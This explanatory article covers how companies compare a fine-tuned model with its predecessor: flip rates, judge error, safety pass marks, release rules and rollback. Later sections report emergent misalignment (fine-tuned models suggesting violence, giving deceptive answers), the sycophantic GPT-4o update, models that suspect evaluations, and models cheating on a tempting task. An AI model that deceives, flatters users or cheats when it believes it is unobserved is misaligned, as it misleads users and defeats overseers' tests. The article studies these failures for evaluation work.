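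Today's assistants usually sample their answers, which adds another source of chance. If a model answers a certain prompt correctly 90% of the time, running it twice gives a right answer followed by a wrong one 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). A hundred such prompts would produce about nine negative flips between two runs of the same model. The company should first run the old model twice and count those flips. If the old model's second run loses 7 answers that its first run got right, the fine-tuned model's 8 losses are close to what sampling alone produces.

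On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses create flips too. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate how many. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among k options:

flips expected from guessing = (1 − old accuracy) / (k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

The formula multiplies the share of questions that the old model got right by luck by the new model's error rate. If the company's 100 prompts had been four-option questions, the result would be 0.30 / 3 × 0.24, or 2.4%. Guessing would then account for about 2.4 of the 8 losses, leaving about 5.6.

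Yan and colleagues offer a different measure, which also works for questions without answer options. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the fine-tuned model would fail on 24% of the 70 prompts that the base model got right, or about 17. The actual 8 losses are 48% of that number. This relative rate helps compare updates with very different accuracies, because a model that makes few mistakes can't have many losses.

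If the two models were equally accurate, the 22 changed results would still split at least as unevenly as 14 to 8 about 29% of the time, so the evidence of a net gain is weak. The eight losses are definite, and the company can examine them.

### How often updates lose correct answers

Echterhoff and colleagues studied what happens when a developer moves a fine-tuned product to a newer base model. They fine-tuned the old and new base models on the same task with the same procedure, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday language understanding, accuracy rose only from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2, but 10.27% of all answers went from right to wrong and slightly more went from wrong to right.

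Updates that raised accuracy a lot tended to cause fewer losses. Between Microsoft's Phi 1 and Phi 1.5, accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 32% to 70%, and the negative flip rate was 2.47%. The rate was low partly because Phi 1 had answered few questions correctly in the first place.

MUSCLE also proposes a remedy of the same name. It trains the new model's added weights further, pulling the model's predictions toward the old model's wherever it predicts the wrong next token, and toward the ordinary updated model's elsewhere. For the move to Llama 2, this cut negative flips on HellaSwag by about 40%, from 10.27% to 6.10%. Accuracy also rose to 79.53%, which would have reduced the flips anyway. The relative measure fell from 52% to 41%, so more than half of the improvement came from the model making fewer mistakes. The method did little when the old model was much weaker. On school mathematics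 problems, it lowered Phi 1.5's accuracy by three points.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured losses across five real updates to instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the share of the old model's right answers that the new model got wrong, and the brackets give the change in overall accuracy in points.

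| Test | Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | Qwen 2 to 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 29.3% (+2.1) | 29.1% (−0.6) | 28.3% (+1.8) | 27.4% (+8.2) | 24.7% (+14.2) |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% (+4.5) | 29.4% (+1.1) | 30.2% (+1.3) | 44.9% (+2.5) | 47.2% (+7.6) |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6% (+3.1) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) |
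| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5.2% (+7.5) | 20.0% (+23.6) | 55.2% (+1.8) | 6.1% (+19.6) | 17.7% (+32.0) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.0% (+1.2) | 19.8% (+6.1) | 23.3% (+13.0) | 10.4% (+6.1) | 25.4% (+18.3) |
| MBPP (programming) | 13.5% (+2.8) | 10.1% (+2.2) | 14.0% (+9.4) | 11.7% (+8.5) | 12.9% (+15.0) |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but on every test, every updated model got some questions wrong that the old model had answered correctly. The percentages for these losses look large partly because they are calculated only from the questions the old model got right. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, the loss on MMLU-Pro was 365 of those 1,245 questions, or 29.3%, which is 12.2% of all 3,000 questions.

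The GPQA row is probably weak evidence of lost knowledge. These models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, and Harmon and colleagues' formula predicts that guessing would produce at least as many flips as Sheng and Lu observed for each of the five updates. Guessing can't explain the losses in programming, where a program has to pass its tests to be counted as correct.

### Predicting which answers will get worse

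If a company could predict the losses, it could send risky requests to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several signals as predictors of loss. They scored each signal by how well it ranked lost answers above retained ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than random, and 1 is perfect.

On MMLU-Pro, the lost answers were largely ones the old model was unsure of. Its low confidence predicted losses with a score between 0.74 and 0.84. On HumanEval the score was between 0.44 and 0.64, close to random. One wrong line can make a fluent program fail, so a model's average confidence in the text may be a poor indicator of whether the program works.

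The new model's confidence was the best signal for multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. But those scores cover only questions that the old model had answered correctly, and a company can't identify those questions among live requests. Across all questions, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because the new model also has low confidence on questions that both models get wrong.

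Other signals compare the probabilities that the two models give to the same text. Adding one of them to the new model's confidence improved predictions on MATH for three of the five updates, raising the score from 0.68 to about 0.77 for the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. These signals also helped on most of the programming comparisons, but they worsened predictions for Mistral on both programming tests. HumanEval had only 10 to 17 lost answers per update, so some of these differences may be noise. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

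Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model in three cases. For Gemma on HumanEval, this recovered 29% of the lost answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. For Llama on MBPP, it recovered 31% but lost as many of the new model's gains, so accuracy didn't change. For the upgrade from Qwen 2 to 2.5 on GSM8K, using the new model's confidence to choose the requests recovered 40% of the lost answers, while using the signal that compared the two models recovered 27%. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company choosing in advance should expect to do worse. The company would also need access to both models' internal probabilities. Running both versions on a large set of old requests is still a more dependable way to find losses.

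### Losses in open-ended answers

Most preference prompts have no answer key, so the company has to decide what counts as a loss. A negative flip requires a standard that the old answer met and the new one didn't, such as "states the correct refund policy". The company can have the judge apply this standard to each answer separately. Losing a pairwise comparison isn't enough, because the judge may have preferred an excellent apology to a good one that still serves the customer well.

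The judge's errors will then create false flips. Suppose both models give acceptable answers to all 100 prompts, and the judge fails 5% of those answers at random. The results will show about five negative flips and five gains, even though nothing changed. People should therefore check the apparent losses before anyone tries to fix them.

For tasks with graded scores, Echterhoff and colleagues report the share of prompts on which the new model scores lower and, separately, the average size of those drops. When they moved from Llama 1 to Llama 2 on a dialogue-summarization task, the average ROUGE score rose from 32.06 to 32.28, but 49% of the summaries scored lower than before. Many of those drops were probably trivial, since replacing a word with a synonym can lower ROUGE. The size of the drop matters more, and a company can choose to ignore declines below a set minimum, such as two marks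 out of ten.

Reading the largest losses is the most useful part of this work. The company can sort its prompts by the drop in score and read both models' answers to the worst 20 or 30. It should also generate a few more answers from each model to see whether the failure recurs. A refund policy that the new model gets wrong every time calls for a different response than one it gets wrong once in ten samples. Some failures are matters of format. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained for programming sometimes put a correct answer inside computer code, where the marking program couldn't find it. A person might have found the answer, but other software that reads the model's output would have missed it too.

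### Results by topic, language and user group

Losses often cluster in one kind of request. Harmon and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions, question by question, on 12 benchmarks with nearly 100 subtopics. The table shows some of their results for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Meta's instruction-tuned version. The figures are shares of all questions, after subtracting the flips expected from guessing.

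| Topic | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.3% | 19.3% |
| Logic | 10.9% | 17.0% |
| Science and technology | 5.9% | 15.1% |
| General knowledge | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Culture | 25.3% | 3.9% |
| All topics | 10.8% | 11.4% |

Instruction tuning helped a great deal with mathematics and did serious damage on "culture", even though the bottom row suggests it made almost no difference. The culture category has only two tasks, about sports and film recommendations. The pretrained model was given worked examples before each question and the tuned model wasn't, so some of the losses may come from the difference in prompts. The researchers also acknowledge that a model that fails to produce an answer hasn't necessarily lost the knowledge.

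Narrow tests can reveal losses that a general benchmark misses. Xie and colleagues wrote 500 test cases for each of ten language skills and used them to compare a small BERT with a larger one on recognizing paraphrases. On one of the tests of active and passive sentences, the small model almost never failed, while the larger one failed 90% of the cases. On a test of synonyms, the small model made no errors and the larger one failed 42% of the cases. Results varied greatly with the random seed, and models tended to pass or fail nearly all the cases for a skill. A benchmark with two or three examples of each skill could easily miss such a failure.

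Changing a prompt, like changing a model, can improve results on one task and worsen them on another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general-purpose rules to the prompts for a small Qwen model. On a task that required answers with citations to supplied documents, passing cases fell from 26 of 30 to 9. Stricter instructions about output format improved results on a different task, extracting data from text. A single average across tasks would have obscured these opposite results.

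The company should also check win rates by language and user group. Suppose its win rate is 64% on 1,000 prompts, of which 900 are in English and 100 in Spanish. A win rate of 66% in English and 46% in Spanish would give that total (594 + 46 = 640 wins). Spanish-speaking customers may be worse off, but they make up too little of the test to lower the overall win rate much. If the judge prefers English replies, the Spanish figure could be too high, so a Spanish speaker should read some of these answers. New customers, people with disabilities and business accounts may also have different needs, so the company should check their results separately if it can identify their requests without intruding on their privacy.

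Checking many groups will produce false alarms. Suppose the fine-tuned model's true win rate is 60% in all of 20 groups, each with 50 prompts and no ties. Each group has about a 6% chance of showing a win rate below 50%, and the chance that at least one does is 69%. Standard corrections for multiple tests reduce false alarms but make it harder to detect a real loss in a small group.

It is better to treat a bad result as a reason to collect more data. If Spanish looks bad, the company can gather 300 new Spanish prompts and run the comparison again. It needs to leave the original 100 out of the second result, because their bad result is what prompted the retest and including them would bias the new estimate downward. The company should also decide before testing which groups would be unacceptable to harm, and include enough prompts from each that a serious decline wouldn't be mistaken for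 chance, as it could be with only ten.

### Why preference prompts miss safety problems

The prompts in common preference tests give models few chances to show dangerous behavior. Arena-Hard-v2.0 consists of difficult technical requests and creative writing, and the MT-Bench study largely neglected safety. HH-RLHF is an exception, since it includes attempts to get harmful answers.

A company's own logs contain real dangerous requests, but very few of them. If one request in 1,000 calls for a refusal, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Even when one appears, a judge instructed to reward helpfulness may rate a fluent harmful answer above a refusal. Deception is even harder to catch, because a confident false claim about a product looks like a good answer when the judge lacks the facts to check it.

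Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research going back to Qi and colleagues in 2023, which found that models became less likely to refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning on small amounts of data, sometimes even when the data contained nothing harmful. One plausible reason is that the training set has no examples of refusing if the assistant in it always does what the customer asks. A model trained on such data could improve on every ordinary request and still become less safe.

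### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also cause failures in areas unrelated to the training data. In a study first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

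Others have since produced the effect by training models on bad advice in various fields and by rewarding cheating on harmless tasks. The cause is still disputed. According to a summary in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), one group found internal features resembling a "misaligned persona" that predict and control the behavior. Another found that different harmful datasets lead models to a shared internal representation of misalignment, and argued that broad misalignment is a more stable solution for the model than a single narrow bad habit.

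Domingues and colleagues built EMERGE, a benchmark that compares each fine-tuned model with the instruction-tuned model it started from. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and tested all 104 resulting models on prompts outside the subject of the training data. The 3,202 test items cover eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dangerous content. Two judge models from different families scored the answers.

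Because some behaviors were already common before fine-tuning, the benchmark expresses each change as a share of the room left for it to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If deceptive answers rose from 60% to 72%, the shift would be the 12-point rise divided by the largest possible rise, 40 points, which gives 0.30. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the worst possible result. The table shows averages over the 13 datasets.

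| Starting model | All eight behaviors | Deception | Dangerous content | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.64 | −23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.28 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.17 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.08 | −14.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.11 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.09 | −12.9 |
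| Gemma 4 31B | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.1 |

Gemma 4 looks nearly unaffected on average, yet it shifted more toward deception than two models with much worse totals. The deception figures are hard to interpret because rates before fine-tuning were already between 46% and 70%, so a small rise produces a large shift. Some of Ministral's result may reflect lost ability, since it also fell 6.7 points on ordinary capability tests. Qwen3.8's result was near zero, but the researchers suggest that LoRA changed relatively little of the model because of its unusual architecture. Full fine-tuning might affect it more, so the result may not mean that the model resists bad data.

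The results also show how a small test can miss a real change. Much of the earlier research relied on eight open-ended questions from the original study. Averaged over the eight models, versions fine-tuned on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions but shifted by 0.18 toward discrimination on EMERGE. Versions fine-tuned on a set of bad mathematics answers also scored zero on the eight questions but shifted by 0.31 toward deception. Scores on the eight questions tracked the overall size of the change fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were much worse at showing which behavior had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior.

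The researchers chose these datasets because they cause misalignment, so the test was severe. For 12 of the 13, they also fine-tuned each model on the same prompts with good answers, and those versions showed almost no shift. That is reassuring for a company that trains on good customer-service replies. It fits poorly with the earlier finding that harmless data can weaken refusals, but the difference may be due to this study's light training, a single pass through the data with LoRA. The researchers also trained each model only once on each dataset, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary with the random seed.

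Screening the training data helps but can't replace testing the model. Domingues and colleagues cite studies in which models became misaligned after training on examples that were each harmless on their own, such as statements of aesthetic preference. A screen that checks examples one at a time could pass all of that data.

A company can compare the safety of a fine-tuned model and its base model by giving both the same separate set of safety prompts. The comparison should count unnecessary refusals as well as missing ones, because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of dangerous requests. The version now in service is a more demanding baseline than a pretrained-only model, which has had no training in refusal and will make almost any fine-tuned assistant look safer.

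### What zero failures can show

Suppose the fine-tuned model passes all 100 safety prompts. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If it fails on a share r of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − r)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives the largest failure rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3 / n

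By the *rule of three*, if there are no failures on 100 prompts, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 4.7%.

| Prompts with no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the 100 prompts were a random sample of customers' requests and the company handles a million requests a year, a 3% failure rate would mean 30,000 failures. A 3% limit may be tolerable for clumsy apologies but not for advice that could injure someone.

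The rule also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only 80%, the limit for 100 prompts rises to about 3.7%. Repeated prompts raise the limit much more. If the 100 prompts are 20 requests in five wordings each, and all five wordings of a request always pass or fail together, the test has only 20 independent observations and the limit is about 14%.

Finding rare harms by random sampling takes many prompts, so safety testers usually write prompts that are likely to provoke them. A hundred such prompts can reveal more than thousands of ordinary ones. Comparing the two models on the same prompts can show that fine-tuning made matters worse, although the failure rate on these prompts isn't the rate customers will experience. If both models pass every prompt, that is weaker evidence that fine-tuning didn't make matters worse. A fine-tuned model that fails on 2% of such prompts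 would still pass all 100 about 13% of the time, and would then look as safe as a base model that never fails.

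## Using the comparison to decide on deployment

The customer-service company now has a win rate, an estimate of the judge's errors and a list of answers that got worse. It still has to decide whether to give the new version to customers. The argument for releasing it has five premises:

1. The test prompts resemble what customers will ask.
2. The judge's preferences track what matters to customers and to the company.
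3. The measured gain is larger than the error in measuring it.
4. The new version hasn't lost any serious ability or safeguard.
5. The baseline was acceptable for this use to begin with.

If all five are true, releasing the new version is reasonable. The win rate is direct evidence only about the third. A model could win every comparison and still have lost a safeguard, or have been fine-tuned from a version that should never have been deployed.

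Some companies don't need the third premise. If the new version costs half as much to run, answers about as good as the old ones may be enough, but the savings don't make up for losing a safeguard.

### How well the premises hold up

Google Cloud advises AutoSxS users to choose examples that represent what their models handle in production. But even prompts taken from a company's logs are often single requests, which leave out the follow-up messages an unhappy customer sends. A model that concedes a little after each complaint may respond well to the first message but promise a full refund by the sixth.

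OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test that is closer to real use. The researchers take anonymized conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off at some point, and have the new model write the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method predicted error trends correctly 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. Predicting a trend is easier than predicting the error rate itself. The method also can't show where the new model would have taken the conversation, because the earlier model wrote all the previous replies.

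A calibration set is not enough to check the second premise. It shows whether the judge agrees with the people who labelled the pairs, but they chose the reply that read better, which may not be the one that helped the customer get the parcel. The company can use old data to check whether customers wrote back less often about the same problem after receiving the kind of reply the judge prefers. If they did, the judge's preferences have some practical value. Otherwise, a higher win rate may not matter much.

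The third premise fails in the company's test on 1,000 prompts. The judge gave the new version a 64% win rate, but correcting this with 200 human verdicts lowered the estimate to 52%, plus or minus about 6 points, so the new version may be slightly better, slightly worse or the same.

Nobody can fully establish the fourth premise, since there is always another ability to test. The company can show that it found no loss above a stated size in the areas it listed beforehand, such as refund rules, personal data, refusals and replies in Spanish. The list should include some topics unrelated to the training data, because emergent misalignment can affect the model's behavior on those too.

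### Better than the old version, but safe enough?

The fifth premise often goes unstated. A comparison is relative, and safety needs an absolute limit.

Suppose the company sells electrical goods, and its old assistant gives dangerous advice in reply to 2% of questions about faults, while the new one does so for 1%. That is a large improvement, but if customers ask 10,000 such questions a year, about 100 replies will still be dangerous. If the company's limit is one dangerous reply in 1,000, neither version is acceptable.

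An improved assistant can cause more harm in total if people use it more. If customers like the new assistant so much that they ask it 30,000 questions a year about faults, it will give 300 dangerous replies, compared with 200 from the old one.

Whether a baseline is acceptable also depends on how it is used. An assistant that drafts replies for trained staff to check can make mistakes that would be unacceptable in replies sent straight to customers. If a fine-tuned model beats that assistant 64% of the time, that does not justify sending its replies without staff review.

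The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives an example of an absolute limit. It bars OpenAI from deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, even if the model wins more comparisons than the previous one. What counts as "sufficient" is a matter of judgment, so an absolute limit should include a number where possible.

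The relative result matters when a flawed version is already in service, because refusing to release a safer replacement leaves customers with the more dangerous one. This is a good argument for replacing the old assistant, but the company could instead send questions about electrical faults to a person until some version meets the limit.

### The case for relying on comparisons

Supporters of automated comparison first argue that it costs less than human evaluation. Commey estimates from earlier studies that 1,000 judgments by a language model cost $10 to $50 and take hours, while 1,000 human judgments cost over $1,000 and take days. A team that tries 50 versions in a year could have a model judge 1,000 answers from each for $500 to $2,500 in total. Human judgments would cost more than $50,000, so in practice the team would test only a few versions.

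Automated comparison costs little enough that a company can test every change, even one that seems minor. Commey suggests a set of 50 to 200 cases, which is small enough to run each time. A set that small can catch obvious damage, but deciding on a release takes a larger one. Providers of hosted models sometimes change them without announcing a new version, so the company may find a regression even when it has changed nothing itself.

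The comparison is repeatable if the evaluator saves the prompts, both sets of answers and the exact version of the judge. A skeptical colleague can then rerun it, swap in another judge or read the disputed pairs. If a manager instead approves a release after trying the model for an afternoon, few companies could later reconstruct the reasons.

The pairwise comparison also happens before anyone outside the company sees the new version. If the new assistant invents refund policies, an evaluator should find out before customers are exposed to them, as they would be in a live experiment.

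The argument I find hardest to dismiss concerns the baseline.

After months of real use, the company knows the old version's complaint rate and usual mistakes. No test can give a new model a record like that. Comparing the two on the same prompts lets the company apply some of what it knows about the old version to the new one, because it can concentrate on the answers that changed.

### The case for using judges only to screen

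On the rival view, an automated judge should decide which versions deserve a closer look, but never which one to release. Suppose a company tries 100 versions, of which 20 are real improvements, and its automated test passes 80% of the improvements and 10% of the rest. The test then passes 16 improvements and 8 other versions. It is excellent for screening, since people have 24 versions to examine instead of 100 and only four improvements are lost. But it is a poor way to make the final decision, because a third of the versions it approves aren't improvements.

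The judge's mistakes can also reverse a result, as they did when Fiedler's judges preferred the less accurate of two models. Commey rates language-model judges "medium" for detecting regressions and human evaluation "high".

People are slow, disagree with one another and also favour confident, well-formatted answers, so adding a human preference vote doesn't correct every fault of an automated one. For example, both the judge and the labellers may prefer a reply that promises a refund the company's policy doesn't allow. The closer review therefore has to include checks of fact and policy as well as more opinions about which reply is better.

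How much the company should rely on the judge depends on how serious a mistake would be and whether the company could undo it. For a change in the tone of delivery updates, a calibrated comparison followed by a cautious release is probably enough. For an assistant that gives medical or electrical advice, the company should use the judge only for screening.

### Rules for making the decision

A *superiority* rule allows a release only if the new version is demonstrably better, meaning that the lower end of the 95% interval for its win rate is above 50%.

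A *non-inferiority* rule allows a release if the new version isn't worse by more than a margin chosen beforehand:

lower bound of the win rate > 0.5 − margin

With a margin of 5 points, the lower bound must be above 45%. This suits a new version that is cheaper, faster or safer, where the company only needs to know that it isn't giving up much quality. The company should base the margin on how much quality customers would accept losing, and choose it before seeing the results so that it can't pick a margin to make the new version pass.

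A non-inferiority test can still require many prompts. With a 5-point margin, 100 prompts and no ties, the new version would need a measured win rate of about 55% to pass. If the two versions are equally good, a company needs about 785 prompts for an 80% chance of passing at that margin, or about 196 with a 10-point margin.

An inaccurate judge makes the superiority rule harder to pass but can make the non-inferiority rule easier. Suppose people prefer the new version only 40% of the time, and the judge makes both kinds of error equally often and has a J of 0.2. The judge will then give the new version a win rate of about 48%. On 2,000 prompts the lower bound is about 46%, so a clearly worse model passes. With enough prompts, almost any model would pass if the judge chose at random. The company should apply the margin to a corrected win rate. It can also run the test on a version it has deliberately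 damaged, because a test that passes this version can't be trusted to catch a worse model.

Small permitted losses can also add up. If each of five releases wins 46% of comparisons against the one before, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the fifth will win only 31% of comparisons with the original. Comparing every new version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would expose the decline.

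Safety needs its own *pass marks*, which no gain elsewhere can offset. The company might require the 95% upper limit on the failure rate to be below 1% for dangerous advice, and set separate thresholds for leaks of personal data and unnecessary refusals. If it averaged these failure rates with the win rate, a model that gave dangerous advice could still pass because its apologies were warmer.

A fourth rule weighs the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let P be the probability that the new version is better, R the cost of releasing a worse version, and H the cost of holding back a better one. The expected cost of releasing is (1 − P) × R, and the expected cost of holding back is P × H. Releasing is cheaper when:

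P > R / (R + H)

This formula shows how cautious the superiority rule is. With a neutral starting assumption, a 95% interval that lies just above 50% means a 97.5% probability that the new version is better. Requiring that much certainty makes sense if wrongly releasing the new version does 39 times as much harm as wrongly holding it back. For a small change that the company can reverse in an hour, the ratio is probably much lower.

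### When the rules disagree

Suppose the company applies these rules to its test on 1,000 prompts. It estimates that releasing a worse version would cost $200,000 in complaints and lost customers, and that holding back a better one would cost $100,000, so it needs P to be above 67%. It also runs 500 separate safety prompts, on which the old version fails 10 times and the new one 4 times.

| Rule | Requirement | Result | Decision |
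|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority, judge's raw verdicts | Lower bound above 50% | 61% | Release |
| Superiority, corrected with human labels | Lower bound above 50% | 46% | Hold |
| Non-inferiority, corrected, 5-point margin | Lower bound above 45% | 46% | Release |
| Expected cost | P above 67% | About 75% | Release |
| Fewer safety failures than the old version | Fewer than 10 | 4 | Release |
| Safety pass mark | Upper limit on failure rate below 1% | 1.8% | Hold |

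The company should set aside the first row, because its interval leaves out the judge's bias. The next three rows are consistent with one another. The new version probably isn't much worse than the old one and may be slightly better. That is enough to justify a change that takes little work and can be reversed, but not to announce that quality has improved.

The pass mark should decide whether the company deploys the new version. That version failed fewer safety prompts than the old one but still too many to pass, so the company should hold it back, fix the failures and test it again. The retest should use new safety prompts, because the fixes will be tailored to the old ones. The old version is in service and did worse on the same prompts, so the company also has an urgent problem with its current assistant. While it works on both versions, it could filter dangerous replies or send the requests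 that prompt them to staff.

A strict pass mark can also reject versions that are good enough to deploy. With 500 prompts, a version can fail at most once and still meet this pass mark. A version whose true failure rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, would pass only about 29% of the time. Testing on more prompts reduces these wrong rejections without raising the permitted failure rate.

### Staged release, A/B tests and rollback

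A company can release a new version in stages. It can first run the new version in *shadow mode*, where it answers live requests but customers see only the old version's replies. This lets the company compare the two versions on current requests at no risk to customers. The company can then let its staff use the new version, give it to 1% of customers, and expand in steps if nothing goes wrong.

Each step needs enough traffic to reveal a problem. If the company handles a million requests a year, 1% of them is about 27 a day. It would have to wait about 110 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that affects one request in 1,000. At 10% of traffic, it would wait about 11 days. A brief 1% stage therefore protects a small company less than a large one.

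In an *A/B test*, the company randomly assigns customers to the old or new version and compares the results. It should assign customers rather than individual requests, so that nobody switches versions mid-conversation. Because each customer sees only one version, the company can measure results that a judge can't, such as whether the customer's problem was solved. Detecting a rise from 80% to 82% in the share of problems solved takes about 6,000 customers in each group.

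An A/B test can measure the wrong thing, just as a judge can. Customers may give a thumbs-up to a reply that promises a refund they can't get, then complain three weeks later. The test should run long enough to record such complaints.

*Rollback* means returning everyone to the previous version. The company has to keep that version ready, including its system prompt and settings, and should decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback. A rollback does not undo all harm, since customers who received a written promise of a refund still have it.

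The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes a broader case for these measures. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent, but the most concerning behavior emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The institute considers testing before release necessary, but argues that control should rest mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization. That seems right for agents that work for hours on a network, though an assistant that answers one question at a time is easier to test in advance.

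### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that passed its tests and was released. But the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

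Before the release, the evidence looked like this:

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good results, including on behavior |
| A/B tests | The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some said the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| Tests for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so even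 a few days exposed a very large number of people to the update.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it measured whether users were pleased, and training had already rewarded the model for pleasing them. Training a model on an automated judge's scores and then reporting its win rate under that judge is circular in the same way, so replacing the judge with human votes wouldn't have solved the problem.

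Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers. The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic to OpenAI, noting that strange models are common during development and that relying on qualitative judgments feels risky. Testers who complain about every version can't be allowed to block every release. But OpenAI could have tested this complaint by writing a few hundred prompts that invite flattery and comparing the old and new versions on them.

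The model's weights may not have been the whole cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The final comparison should therefore test exactly what users will get, including the system prompt and any memory of earlier conversations.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to let some volunteers try certain models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

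### Comparing gpt-oss with other models before release

A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, because anyone can keep a copy and fine-tune it. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compares that version with other models.

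The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, the fine-tuned gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public, but it didn't substantially advance them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison with o3 could support a conclusion about safety because o3 already had a rating on an absolute scale. A model less capable than one below the limit should also be below it, provided that the rating was right and the researchers came close to the worst that outsiders could do. The customer-service company's win rate over its base model isn't tied to an absolute rating.

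The comparison with other open models supports a weaker conclusion, because it estimates only how much danger the release adds to what is already available. If every developer releases a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase can be large even though each step looks acceptable. Quality can slowly decline in the same way over a series of releases, each judged non-inferior to the one before.

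### Models that suspect a test

All of these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when it suspects it is being evaluated. That assumption has become doubtful for the most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests new models for the British government, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected.

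A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure whether it does. An investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how much awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The score was 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

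A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
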